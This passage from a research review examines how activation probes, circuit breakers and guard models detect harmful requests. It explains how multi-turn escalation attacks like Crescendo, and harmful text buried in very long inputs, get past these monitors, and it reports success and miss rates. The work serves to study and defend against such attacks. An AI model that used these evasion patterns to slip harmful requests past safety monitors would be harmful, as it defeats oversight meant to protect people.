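If harm has a recognisable form in the hidden states, developers can train a model to break off whenever that form appears. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* by fine-tuning a model on one set of harmful answers and another set of text on which the model should stay unchanged, including instructional conversations from the UltraChat dataset.

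On the harmful set, the training minimised

max(0, cosine similarity between the original model's state and the new model's state)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For harmful answers, the training lowered the similarity between the model's new and old states to 0 and pushed it no further. On the other set, it kept the new states close to the old ones. A model with circuit breakers that starts on a harmful answer tends to lapse into gibberish because it no longer has the state it needs to continue.

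The group tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Some of the attacks were very strong, and one altered the model's internal states directly. The average rate of harmful compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and in Mistral-7B it fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed.

The argument that this would work on new attacks was that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicited it. If so, a defence needs to cover only the kinds of harmful output, not every way of asking for them. But in a transformer, the state at each token of an answer depends on all the text before it. The argument therefore holds only if the harmful part of the state stays much the same whether the answer follows a blunt demand or a long conversation about history.

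Zou and colleagues also trained probes to read the states, using the same two sets of text. They applied the probes to every token of the model's answer and stopped the answer if any token scored as harmful. In Llama-3, compliance averaged over five test settings was 32.6% with no added defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers did not know about the probes, so the probe figures are probably too favourable.

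The defence already appeared to depend on its training data. The group split the harmful examples into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted attacks best in its own category, and its resistance in other categories depended largely on how closely its training data resembled the test data. The group focused on single-turn conversations and limited its claims to them.

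### Harmfulness and refusal at neighbouring tokens

By 2025, many researchers treated the refusal direction as a measure of harm. Zhao and colleagues questioned this after noticing that chat models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. Refusal therefore seemed to form at those tokens, although the last instruction token can also attend to the whole request.

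This led them to compare the two positions. As described earlier, states grouped by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by refusal at the final template token. They also checked adjacent positions, and their longer account reports that only the last instruction token showed the grouping by harmfulness. A probe that is off by a token or two may therefore measure something quite different.

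Grouping alone can't show that the model treats harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts, and steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers therefore devised a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

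A commenter on the group's LessWrong post objected that answering "No" is not a refusal, so a direction that produces this answer may not represent refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction does, and that it may promote words with a negative or declining sense. The objection makes the meaning of the refusal direction less clear, but it doesn't affect the finding that the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment.

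The researchers then built Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by the group its state falls into. In tests on Qwen2, it identified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. However, the harmfulness direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did.

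*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) later rebuilt both directions by the same method and tested them on other prompts, with less encouraging results. In one condition, 94% of the requests that the model refused, but only 27% of those it answered, exceeded a threshold on the refusal direction that only 1% of harmless prompts exceeded. The harmfulness direction separated refused from answered requests in the same way. If this is typical, a harmfulness probe mostly flags requests that the model would refuse anyway and misses many of the harmful requests that it would answer, where a monitor is most needed.

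Zhao and colleagues derived the two groupings from plain instructions with no jailbreak template. Their last instruction token comes at the end of a request that is itself harmful. In an escalating conversation, the last instruction may be a short, innocent question, and the hidden state at its final token can reflect the harm only if attention carries that information forward from earlier turns.

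### The same goal in one message and in several

Models often refuse a request made in a single prompt but fulfil it over the course of a conversation. Users who escalate often build each request on what the model has just written. In 2026, two evaluations measured how much difference this makes.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, tested 132 harmful goals both by putting the whole goal in one message and by having another language model, acting as the user, pursue it over several turns. The simulated user followed a prepared plan and adapted each question to the previous reply.

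| Model | Harm score, one message | Harm score, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

GPT-5-mini looks perfectly safe in the first column but gave harmful help in the second. The gap between the columns is probably larger here than for harmful requests in general, because Guo and colleagues kept only goals that break down naturally into at least three stages. A longer conversation also gives the model more opportunities to produce something harmful.

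*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations of two to six turns with single-message attacks that another model had written for the same harmful aims. This was a harder comparison because the single messages also tried to get past the target model's safeguards. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single messages did worst, extending the attack to six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

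These success rates depend heavily on the judge. For one model tested by Song and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Llama Guard judged 83.3% of the attack conversations successful, while GPT-4o-mini judged 26.6% successful. The gap in success rates between single-message and multi-message attacks is too large and too consistent to attribute to the choice of judge, but its exact size is uncertain.

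These tests measure only behaviour. A model that helps in the fifth turn might have failed to represent the harm, or might have represented it and answered anyway, as Zhao and colleagues found with some single-message jailbreaks. To tell which happened, researchers have to examine the model's activations during the conversation.

### Reading a harmful answer with more and more of its history

Bullwinkel and colleagues used Crescendo, an escalating attack that some of them had helped develop, to compare Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the version that had circuit breakers. For each of ten harmful goals, an attacking model made 20 attempts on each version. In each attempt, it could take up to ten turns and could back up and rephrase up to ten times. A second language model judged the results.

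The Crescendo attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had reported a much lower average, 3.8%, for unseen single-turn attacks on models with circuit breakers. The two tests used different goals, attackers and judges, so it is fairer to compare how much the defence helped in each. Circuit breakers cut successful single-turn attacks by about 90% and successful Crescendo attacks by about 16%. Crescendo's success rate against the model with circuit breakers ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%, depending on the goal.

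For the internal measurements, the group closely studied five conversations. They conducted these by hand because the automated judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success. All five got past the circuit breakers.

They trained probes to recognise harmful answers, using 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges from the circuit breaker data. Each exchange consisted of one prompt and one answer. They saved the hidden state at every token of every answer and used each state as a training example, with the same label as its answer. The states came from the last layer of the original model and from layer 20 of the model with circuit breakers, where the circuit breakers act. The probes were small neural networks with the same design as those of Zou and colleagues.

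The probes reached test accuracies of 0.997 and 0.999. These figures are probably somewhat inflated because the group split the data randomly by token, so tokens from the same answer, which share a subject and a prompt, could be in both the training and test data. Splitting by conversation would have been a stricter test of whether the probes could handle new material.

In the main experiment, the group kept the harmful answer fixed and varied what came before it. They first gave the model only the last question and its answer, then added earlier turns one at a time until the whole conversation was restored. At each step, they measured the share of the answer's tokens that the probe classified as harmful. Since the answer stayed the same, any change in that share had to come from the context.

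The share tended to fall as more turns were added back. In four of the five conversations, it dropped sharply with the first added turn. With the full conversation in place, the answer's states were closer to the harmless training data than to the harmful data in both models. The fifth conversation did not show this early drop, and the group suggested that its subject might lie outside the range of the harmful training examples.

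PCA plots showed the same movement in the model with circuit breakers. With the full conversation, the answer's states mostly overlapped with those of harmless answers. When the group replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the states moved towards those of harmful answers. The plots for the original model are hard to interpret because the two plotted dimensions captured only 6.7% of the variation in its states.

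The group then changed the context in three other ways to find out which part of it mattered:

- They put the whole conversation, including the model's earlier answers, into a single user message. The readings were almost identical to those for the ordinary conversation. In four of the five cases, the model with circuit breakers also still gave a harmful answer.
- They blocked the final answer from attending to the model's earlier answers. In some conversations more of the final answer then read as harmful, while in others there was much less change.
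- They replaced the conversation with the harmful goal, stated outright. The share of tokens that read as harmful rose substantially in every conversation.

The first result rules out the explanation that the model was more willing to continue because the template marked the earlier answers as its own. Removing those marks made almost no difference, so the effect came from the text itself. The second result suggests that the model's own mild, informative answers sometimes help make the next answer look harmless, but that the user's questions can be enough without them.

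Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that escalation works by keeping the model's hidden states in a "benign" region. No single question is openly harmful, so none pushes the hidden states out of that region. By the last turn, the model has everything it needs to write the harmful answer but still represents that answer as harmless, so it does not refuse.

### Has the state changed, or has the probe failed?

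The experiment shows that a probe that could detect harm after one question had more difficulty detecting it after several. The proposed explanation goes beyond this result to make claims about what the model represents and why it complies. The group acknowledges that the probes may be responding to some other difference between the training data and the conversations rather than to the model's representation of harmfulness.

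That possibility should be taken seriously because the probes were trained only on single exchanges, and their readings fell most sharply when the group added a second one, which is where the input stops resembling the training data. The single-message version doesn't settle the matter. It removes the turn markers, but the text is still a long discussion of a kind that the harmful training examples lacked. The harmless examples came partly from instructional conversations, so a probe could have learned to treat a patient, educational tone, which escalating conversations also have, as a sign of harmlessness.

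The labels add to the problem, because every token of a harmful answer counted as harmful in training, including words such as "the" and "then". The probe can recognize such a word as harmful only from its context, which in the training data could include an openly harmful request. It may therefore have learned to detect harmful requests as well as harmful content in the answer. This would explain why stating the goal outright raised the readings so much. It can't be the full explanation, though, because the readings were usually also high when the answer followed only the last question, which was often innocuous on its own.

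The study also doesn't test the same harmful answer after several turns about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, which would help separate the two explanations. If the probe's readings fell by as much as before, the probe would be failing on long inputs. If they stayed high, the escalating conversation would be changing how the model represents the answer. A comparison with harmless conversations of similar length and subject would also show whether harmful ones still score higher, even if both score low.

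Both models complied, which fits the group's explanation. But compliance is equally consistent with a state that still contains a harm signal the model doesn't use. The group measured the states but did not intervene on them, for example by adding the missing harmfulness back and checking whether the model refused. Their evidence therefore supports a claim about what a given probe can read, and only suggests what the states contain or what the model uses.

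The monitor misses the harm in either case, but the remedy differs. Training the probe on conversations should restore much of its accuracy if it is outside its training range, but will help much less if the state itself has become like that of a harmless answer. The monitor would then have to use something other than that state. There is some evidence that probes can work on conversations. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* describes a detector that combines probes at several layers and outperformed Llama Guard 3 on a set of benchmarks that included multi-turn jailbreaks. In 2026, researchers examined a third possibility, that what a direction separates changes as a conversation goes on.

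### Answer tokens are not the last input position

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured states in the middle of an answer, whereas many monitors read the last state before the answer begins. Harm can be easier or harder to detect at one point than at the other. During the answer, the harmful text already written is part of the input, which makes the harm easier to recognise. Before the answer, a monitor has to detect the harm from the conversation alone.

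In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues found that jailbreaks work by suppressing either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction while the model processes the prompt. Models could still recognise the harm later, while writing the answer, so a low harmfulness reading before the answer doesn't mean the reading will stay low during it.

On the other hand, the state at a word in the middle of an answer has to help predict the next word, which may have little to do with whether the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* found better separation at reply-opening markers, so the last input position could retain a signal that the answer's own tokens have lost.

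The falling readings are therefore only indirect evidence about whether the last input state integrates an escalating conversation. In September 2026, researchers who took readings at input positions during multi-turn attacks got a different result.

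## Short harmful passages in very long inputs, January to August 2026

Detecting harm in a long document is in one way simpler than detecting it in an escalating conversation, because a monitor only has to find a few harmful sentences among thousands of harmless ones. Two studies from 2026 measured how well monitors do this. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini score every token of an input and then combine the scores. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) studied guard models and the last position, from which these models give their verdict.

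### One request among 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble questions people ask when defending a network, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions, so false alarms are a constant risk. The group took hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training set of 3,175 inputs contained 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks.

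For most of the probes, the group left long inputs out of training because of the expense and built them only for testing. They started from coding questions that users had sent to Gemini, had Gemini reproduce several openly licensed code repositories on a related subject, and put the code before or after the question. These harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit of about a million. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. They then discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because their requests matched the short training data.

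The test therefore measures whether a probe that has learned to recognise attacks in short prompts can find one in a very long input.

### Four ways to combine token scores

The simplest probe scores the state xⱼ at each of the n positions and takes the average:

mean score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

If a 30-token request sits in an input of 900,000 tokens, it supplies one thirty-thousandth of this average.

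An attention probe learns how much each token should count. A small neural network first turns each state into a shorter vector yⱼ. A query vector q then sets the weights, and a value vector v sets the scores:

attention score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

The probe adds up the results of several such heads. The weights are a softmax over the whole input, so harmless tokens dilute harmful ones, as they do inside the transformer. A query learned from short prompts may give an attack enough weight to stand out among a few thousand tokens but not among 900,000.

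Taking the maximum avoids dilution:

maximum score = maxⱼ (v·yⱼ)

The probe again adds the results over its heads. Kramár and colleagues call this design MultiMax. Extra harmless text can't lower the score but can raise it, because each token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, an input of 900,000 harmless tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one.

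The rolling attention probe is a compromise. For each head, it computes the attention score over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps the highest result:

rolling score = maxₜ [ Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) ], with both sums running over the ten tokens that end at t

Text outside the window isn't included in the fraction, so it can't dilute the score. A single odd token also affects the score less than it would with a plain maximum, unless q gives it nearly all the weight in its window.

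### What the probes missed

The group chose each probe's threshold on short prompts, counting a false alarm in ordinary use as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The table also includes a linear probe with a moving average and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the input.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
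|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Trained with attention, read with maximum | 0.0% | 2.70% | 43.97% | 70.49% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

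The mean probe missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of long ones. To build the moving-average probe, the group trained a mean probe in the usual way and changed only how it combined the token scores. At each token, the probe averages the new score with the running average so far, and its output is the highest value reached. This probe missed only 1.73% of long attacks. The states near the harmful request must therefore have held the evidence in a form that a linear probe trained on short prompts could read, but averaging over the whole input lost it.

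The moving average also flagged 13.55% of harmless long inputs, which would be far too many for a company whose traffic is nearly all harmless. The plain maximum flagged 43.97% of them. Rolling attention kept both kinds of error low, at 3.03% and 1.23%, without training on any long inputs.

Training on long inputs was just as effective. It cut the attention probe's misses from 87.88% to 1.34%, so attention pooling can find a short passage in a very long input. But the training cost 22 times as much, because the hidden states of so many million-token inputs don't fit in the processors' memory. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes another difficulty, which is that when harmful examples are rare, training does little to make the probe attend to the few tokens that identify them. In its tests on model answers, an attention probe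 did worse than mean pooling, especially on long answers. Balancing the two classes narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The attention probe might have caught more attacks with a lower threshold. It flagged none of the harmless long inputs and missed nearly nine in ten attacks, although Kramár and colleagues write that attention pooling triggers too often on long inputs. Still, the ranking of the methods does not depend on one choice of threshold. With a stricter setting that gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, the mean probe missed every long attack, the attention probe missed 92.21% and the rolling probe missed 9.96%.

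A window of harmless text can score high if it contains alarming words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) also averages scores over a sliding window, and adds a training penalty when the windows that count most in a harmless exchange disagree, to keep one cluster of keywords from deciding the result.

None of the probes in the table reads the last state alone, so these results don't show whether that state had lost the harmful request. The miss rates also combine all three placements, although the request was right next to the last position when it came at the very end and nearly a million tokens away when it came at the start. A last-position probe might have done well on requests at the very end.

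On short texts, the last token can be the best one to read. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared pooling methods on texts of at most 512 tokens. Reading the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, versus 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. The Gemini results therefore support reading every position in very long inputs, where the relevant text may be far from the end, but they don't support avoiding the last position in general.

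### Multi-turn attacks gained much less

Better pooling helped far less with multi-turn attacks. The miss rate fell from 35.91% to 26.25% with rolling attention and to 29.34% with training on long inputs. Two probes missed very few of these attacks, but they also flagged 70% and 75% of harmless conversations about security, so they distinguished poorly between the two.

The attacks began with harmless or ambiguous questions and escalated until they were explicitly malicious. The rolling probe still missed about a quarter of the conversations, even though a probe that scores every token had an openly harmful message to detect. The test data therefore don't support attributing the misses to harm that no single message contains. The misses resemble a result Bullwinkel and colleagues found in Llama-3, where a probe scored the same harmful answer as less harmful when more of the conversation preceded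 it.

A simpler explanation is that multi-turn attacks made up just 1.3% of the training examples. The attention probe trained on long inputs learned from long stretches of code with one request attached, which prepared it poorly for conversations that change gradually. Training on several thousand escalating conversations would help decide between the two explanations.

The prompted Gemini model, which is given the text of the whole conversation, missed only 13.51% of multi-turn attacks but raised false alarms on 19.67% of the harmless security conversations. All the reported false-alarm rates are multiples of 1/61, which implies a test set of about 61 conversations, so these rates are rough.

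### The verdict at the last position

The six guard models whose internals Chen and colleagues examined compute their "safe" and "unsafe" scores from the last token of the input, which the researchers call the decision token. A guard model can classify a harmful input correctly only if the state at this token reflects the harm, so guard models test the last position more directly than the Gemini probes do.

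The group built two sets of inputs. For the first, Benign-Fill, they took short texts labelled safe or unsafe from 17 safety benchmarks and padded each with Wikipedia passages to a total of between 256 and 32,768 words. They placed the labelled text at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. The harmful share of the input shrinks as the length grows, so a fall in detection could come from the greater length or the smaller share.

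The second set, Needle-Repeat, separates the two causes. The group filled each input with copies of one harmful text, so the inputs grew longer but stayed harmful throughout.

They tested 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. They measured unsafe recall, the share of harmful inputs that a model labels unsafe.

| Input | Unsafe recall at 256 words | Unsafe recall at 32,768 words |
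|---|---|---|
| Benign-Fill | 76.04% | 25.10% |
| Needle-Repeat | 85.41% | 67.50% |

Recall fell by 51 points when the added text was harmless and by 18 points when it was copies of the harmful passage. Dilution is therefore the larger cause, as the group concludes, but length also matters. If the two sets of inputs are comparable, length accounts for about a third of the loss. They may not be quite comparable, because an input made of hundreds of copies is unlike anything in the guard models' training data, and a model can recognise it as harmful without having to find one short passage.

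The loss varied too much between models to be an unavoidable result of the transformer design at these lengths. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, an open guard model from OpenAI, fell only from 83.73% to 68.91% on Benign-Fill, while Google's ShieldGemma-9B fell from 41.45% to zero.

Average recall on safe inputs hardly changed, and it rose in 11 of the 15 settings. Long inputs mainly made those models more inclined to call everything safe, rather than confusing them, so a lower threshold at greater lengths might recover some of the lost recall. The recall figures depend on each model's decision rule, so they can't show how well the last state still ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones.

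Models also detected the harmful text better when it was at the start or end of the input than in the middle, with a gap of 31 points for user prompts of about 16,000 words. This agrees with Barbero and colleagues' suggestion that information is hardest to retrieve from the middle of a long input. The advantage of being near the decision token was not dependable, though. With the harmful text at the very end, recall fell from 55.49% for prompts of 16,384 words to 31.27% for prompts of 32,768 words.

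In a smaller test of six guard models, unsafe recall also fell with filler other than Wikipedia text: from 68.7% to 27.3% with real chat conversations, from 83.7% to 49.0% with code, and from 71.7% to 38.7% with Chinese text. Filler on the same subject as the harmful text made detection slightly easier than random filler did.

### From attention to the verdict

To find out why recall falls, Chen and colleagues measured attention from the decision token to the harmful text, averaged over all heads and layers. Between the shortest and longest Benign-Fill inputs, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model. The drop was much smaller than the 128-fold increase in input length, so the models must still have distinguished the harmful text from the rest to some extent. In the Needle-Repeat inputs, attention to the harmful text did not fall.

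They then measured the margin between the two possible verdicts:

margin = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe)

Each logit here is the model's score for a verdict, a weighted sum of the numbers in the last state after rescaling, so the margin works much like a linear probe on the last position, with weights that fine-tuning has already set. As harmless text was added, the margin shrank in all six models and often became negative in several of them, which means a verdict of "safe". The margin showed no such general shift with Needle-Repeat.

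Attention, margin and recall all fall with length, so they would be correlated even if they were otherwise unrelated. The group therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of each quantity that length predicts. Across 48 combinations of model and length, the partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. These figures are consistent with attention affecting the margin and the margin affecting the verdict, but the group says they don't prove causation.

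Two interventions give stronger evidence. In the first, the group hid everything except the harmful text and the template in inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, and unsafe recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead left an equal amount of harmless text visible, recall fell to 24.0%. The improvement therefore depended on which text stayed visible, not only on how much. The models still gave an "unsafe" verdict almost a quarter of the time with the harmful text hidden, which suggests that some of the apparent successes on long inputs were not due to that text.

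The second intervention changed only a few attention heads. In each model, a small set of heads in the middle and later layers attended much more strongly to the harmful text than to the filler at every length. The group selected the top 5% by this measure, multiplied the attention from the decision token to the harmful text in those heads by 2, 4 or 8, and rescaled the weights to sum to one. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

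This shows that the models use the information these heads carry to the last position. But even the strongest change recovered less than a third as much as hiding the filler did. The remaining loss probably has several sources, including other heads and the states at intermediate positions, which this intervention did not change.

Most of the same heads were already present in the models that developers fine-tuned into guard models. Fine-tuning strengthened these heads rather than shifting their function to others, so it is plausible that ordinary chat models also have heads that can carry information from a buried passage to the last position. But fine-tuning trains a guard model to put a safety verdict at that position, whereas a chat model has to begin a reply there. A chat model may therefore carry less information about the harm to the last position, or carry it in a form that affects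 the reply differently.

It is also possible that a failing guard model's last state still represents the harmful content in a form that the model's output doesn't use. The group inferred what that state represented from the model's verdict and did not train a separate probe on it at each length.

The inputs are synthetic, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Each Benign-Fill input contains a single labelled text inserted into other material. A real user who hides a request in a document can connect the request to the surrounding text, refer back to it at the end, or split it up.

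### Checking a long input in pieces

Since dilution causes most of the loss, the obvious remedy is to undo it. In chunked detection, the group cut the input into separate pieces of 64 to 512 words and ran the guard model on each. If g(cᵢ) is the verdict on piece i, the overall verdict is

g(c₁) OR g(c₂) OR … OR g(cₙ)

so one unsafe piece makes the whole input unsafe. A harmful text that takes up 0.5% of a long document may fill most of a 128-word piece.

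For inputs of 32,768 words, splitting the text into 256-word pieces raised the average F1 score of the six guard models from 40.21 to 78.10. F1 balances the share of harmful inputs caught against the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. At 256 words, length was not yet hurting detection, and chunking slightly lowered the score.

Their second method, attention-head sharpening, leaves the input whole and divides the attention logits in the selected heads by a number below one. If the harmful text already has somewhat higher logits than the filler, this widens the gap and gives the harmful text more weight. Methods that scale logits with context length use the same operation, but here it applies only to heads that already favour harmful text. The best setting raised F1 at 32,768 words to 56.22.

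For the final comparison, the group chose settings based on the input's length and whether it was a prompt or an answer, and did not let either method overturn an "unsafe" verdict. Across five sets of tests, chunking raised the main score by an average of 21.79 points and sharpening raised it by 12.56. Chunking works with any guard model, even one available only through an online service, while sharpening requires access to the model's internals. PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, gained almost nothing from either method.

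Chunking causes more false alarms, for the same reason that taking the maximum over tokens does. On the main test set, the false-positive rate rose from 16.92% to 29.40% with chunking and to 21.94% with sharpening. The rate grew with the number of pieces. With 64-word pieces, the guard models wrongly flagged 21.78% of harmless 256-word inputs and 75.45% of harmless 32,768-word inputs. With 512-word pieces, they wrongly flagged 34.93% of the harmless 32,768-word inputs.

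Even these rates may make the method look better than it is. The group discarded every passage from the Wikipedia filler that any of a set of guard models flagged. Ordinary legal files, medical records and crime novels have not been filtered this way, so the method would probably flag them more often.

A separate experiment shows that dilution can matter in quite short inputs. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) placed each of 94 hateful texts second in a sequence of four pieces, with news articles of about 300 words each in the other three places, and asked chat models to translate the whole sequence. A guard model checked the input first.

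| Guard in front of GPT-5.2 | Harmful text alone | Among news articles | Among news articles, checked in 300-word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

The figures are the share of texts for which GPT-5.2 produced a harmful translation. When three news articles surrounded the harmful text, Llama Guard 3 failed to prevent harmful translations of about three-quarters of the texts, but checking the input in pieces restored nearly all of its protection. With the older Llama Guard, about a third of the texts still led to a harmful translation even when the input was checked in pieces. OpenAI's service worked nearly as well without this change, which is further evidence that the weakness is specific to certain monitors.

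The study also tested whether the chat models themselves refused to translate harmful text. Each input had ten pieces, about 1,000 tokens in total, with copies of a hateful text at the start and any harmless pieces after them. As the harmful share rose from 10% to 100%, the rate of harmful translations fell by 49 points in Gemma and 32 points in GPT-4 Turbo. In another test, with no harmless text added, an instruction to check the material for safety first brought harmful translations below 5% in five of six models. These models could recognise the harm but often didn't use that ability when told only to translate.

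### Harm that no piece contains

Checking pieces separately works for a short harmful passage because one piece contains everything needed to recognise it. The conversation about the clinic has no such piece. Suppose the court order falls in one piece, the question about the evening shift in another and the question about the staff exit in a third. An accurate guard model should pass all three, and combining their "safe" verdicts with OR gives "safe". Even a better guard model could catch the conversation only by flagging one of these ordinary pieces, and then it would also flag people with innocent reasons for asking when a clinic closes.

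Splitting a conversation into chunks can also hide escalating harm. "How did they make them?" looks innocent if the chunk begins after the user has named the weapon. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) makes the general objection that judging a long text one sentence at a time overlooks how harmful content interacts with the text around it. *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on a guard model, notes that many risks emerge only across a long document or a conversation of many turns, and therefore includes tests of up to 32,000 tokens.

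Chunking is more restrictive than the rolling windows in the Gemini probes. A rolling probe combines scores from ten neighbouring tokens, but Gemini computes each token's state with attention to all the input before it. The state at "staff exit" can therefore, in principle, reflect a court order 50,000 tokens earlier, and a probe could detect this. When a guard model runs separately on each chunk, no attention passes between chunks, so no state can reflect both passages if they fall in different chunks.

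Overlapping the pieces helps only when a boundary would otherwise split a harmful passage. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model for user prompts, covers inputs of unlimited length with a sliding window, but two facts further apart than the window's length never appear in the same window. A wider window can bring more of the parts together, but it also brings back the dilution that shorter pieces avoid.

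## How harm and refusal directions shift over a conversation, 2026

A probe that reads the whole conversation avoids the gaps between pieces, but researchers usually fit it on single prompts, so they have to assume that the direction separating harmful from harmless states at the first message still does so at the twentieth. Several studies from 2026 tested assumptions like this. They looked for what is usually called "drift", a term that covers three different changes, and the remedy depends on which one has happened.

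### Three kinds of drift

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Among single prompts, harmful requests average (1, 0) and harmless ones average (−1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe flags any request whose first number is above zero. It catches 84% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones.

One kind of drift is movement along this fixed direction. For example, a conversation starts near −1 with a harmless question and reaches +1 by the sixth turn because the user is now asking for something harmful. The probe is working correctly, since it is meant to detect this movement.

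In a threshold shift, long conversations score lower than single prompts, whatever they are about. If both averages fall by 2, the harmful average drops from 1 to −1 and the harmless average from −1 to −3. The probe still ranks conversations as well as before, but the old threshold of zero now catches only 16% of the harmful ones. Moving the threshold to −2 restores the earlier detection rate.

In a rotation, the averages stay 2 apart, but the line between them turns. Suppose its cosine with the old direction falls to 0.3, a turn of about 73 degrees. The harmful average is now (0.3, 0.95) and the harmless average (−0.3, −0.95). The old probe reads only the first number, so the gap it sees is

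2 × 0.3 = 0.6

Refitting the probe on these conversations would recover the full gap of 2, which changing the old probe's threshold cannot do.

| | Gap seen by old probe | Gap seen by refitted probe | AUROC of old probe | Harmful caught at old threshold | Harmless flagged at old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| After threshold shift | 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 16% | 0.1% |
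| After rotation | 0.6 | 2 | 0.66 | 62% | 38% |

If the cosine fell below zero, the old probe would score harmful conversations lower than harmless ones. At −0.3, its AUROC would be 0.34, worse than guessing.

Fitting a new probe at each turn shows whether the distinction can still be read from the activations. A low cosine similarity between the old and new probes doesn't prove that the model's representation has changed, because a model can encode the same distinction along several directions and each probe may use a different one.

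*Don't Ask* (2026) measured movement along fixed directions in eight models over ten turns, using probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. The wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations from the first turn to the tenth, but only 0.17 of that came after the second turn. After the first turn, the probes still distinguished conversations in which the model was told to take opposite ends of a concept, though less sharply for interest and impulsivity. None of these concepts is about harm, so part of the drop that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when they added one earlier turn may come from having any earlier exchange.

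*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) looked for rotation by fitting a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion. The directions became more alike as the discussion went on, so most of the rotation happened early. Some turns may have had as few as five examples of each class, which would make their directions noisy. The study used these results to justify fitting one direction on all turns together, and developers of a safety monitor could do the same if they had labelled conversations.

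Threshold shifts can be severe. Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues tested a detector called GradSafe in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026). GradSafe computes how the model's weights would need to change to make a reply starting with "Sure" more likely, then compares that change with a fixed reference for unsafe prompts. It uses a gradient rather than a hidden state, but the fixed reference raises the same problem.

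The detector separated human-written multi-turn jailbreaks from synthetic conversations with an AUROC of 0.98. Against real WildChat conversations, the AUROC fell to 0.76, and the threshold chosen on synthetic data flagged over 90% of the harmless WildChat conversations. A new threshold would fix the false alarms but not the lower AUROC. On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, scoring each user message separately gave an AUROC of 0.50, and scoring longer stretches ranked the attacks below ordinary conversations. The detector received only the user's messages, which may partly explain these results, since Crescendo builds on the model's replies.

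### When right and wrong answers change places

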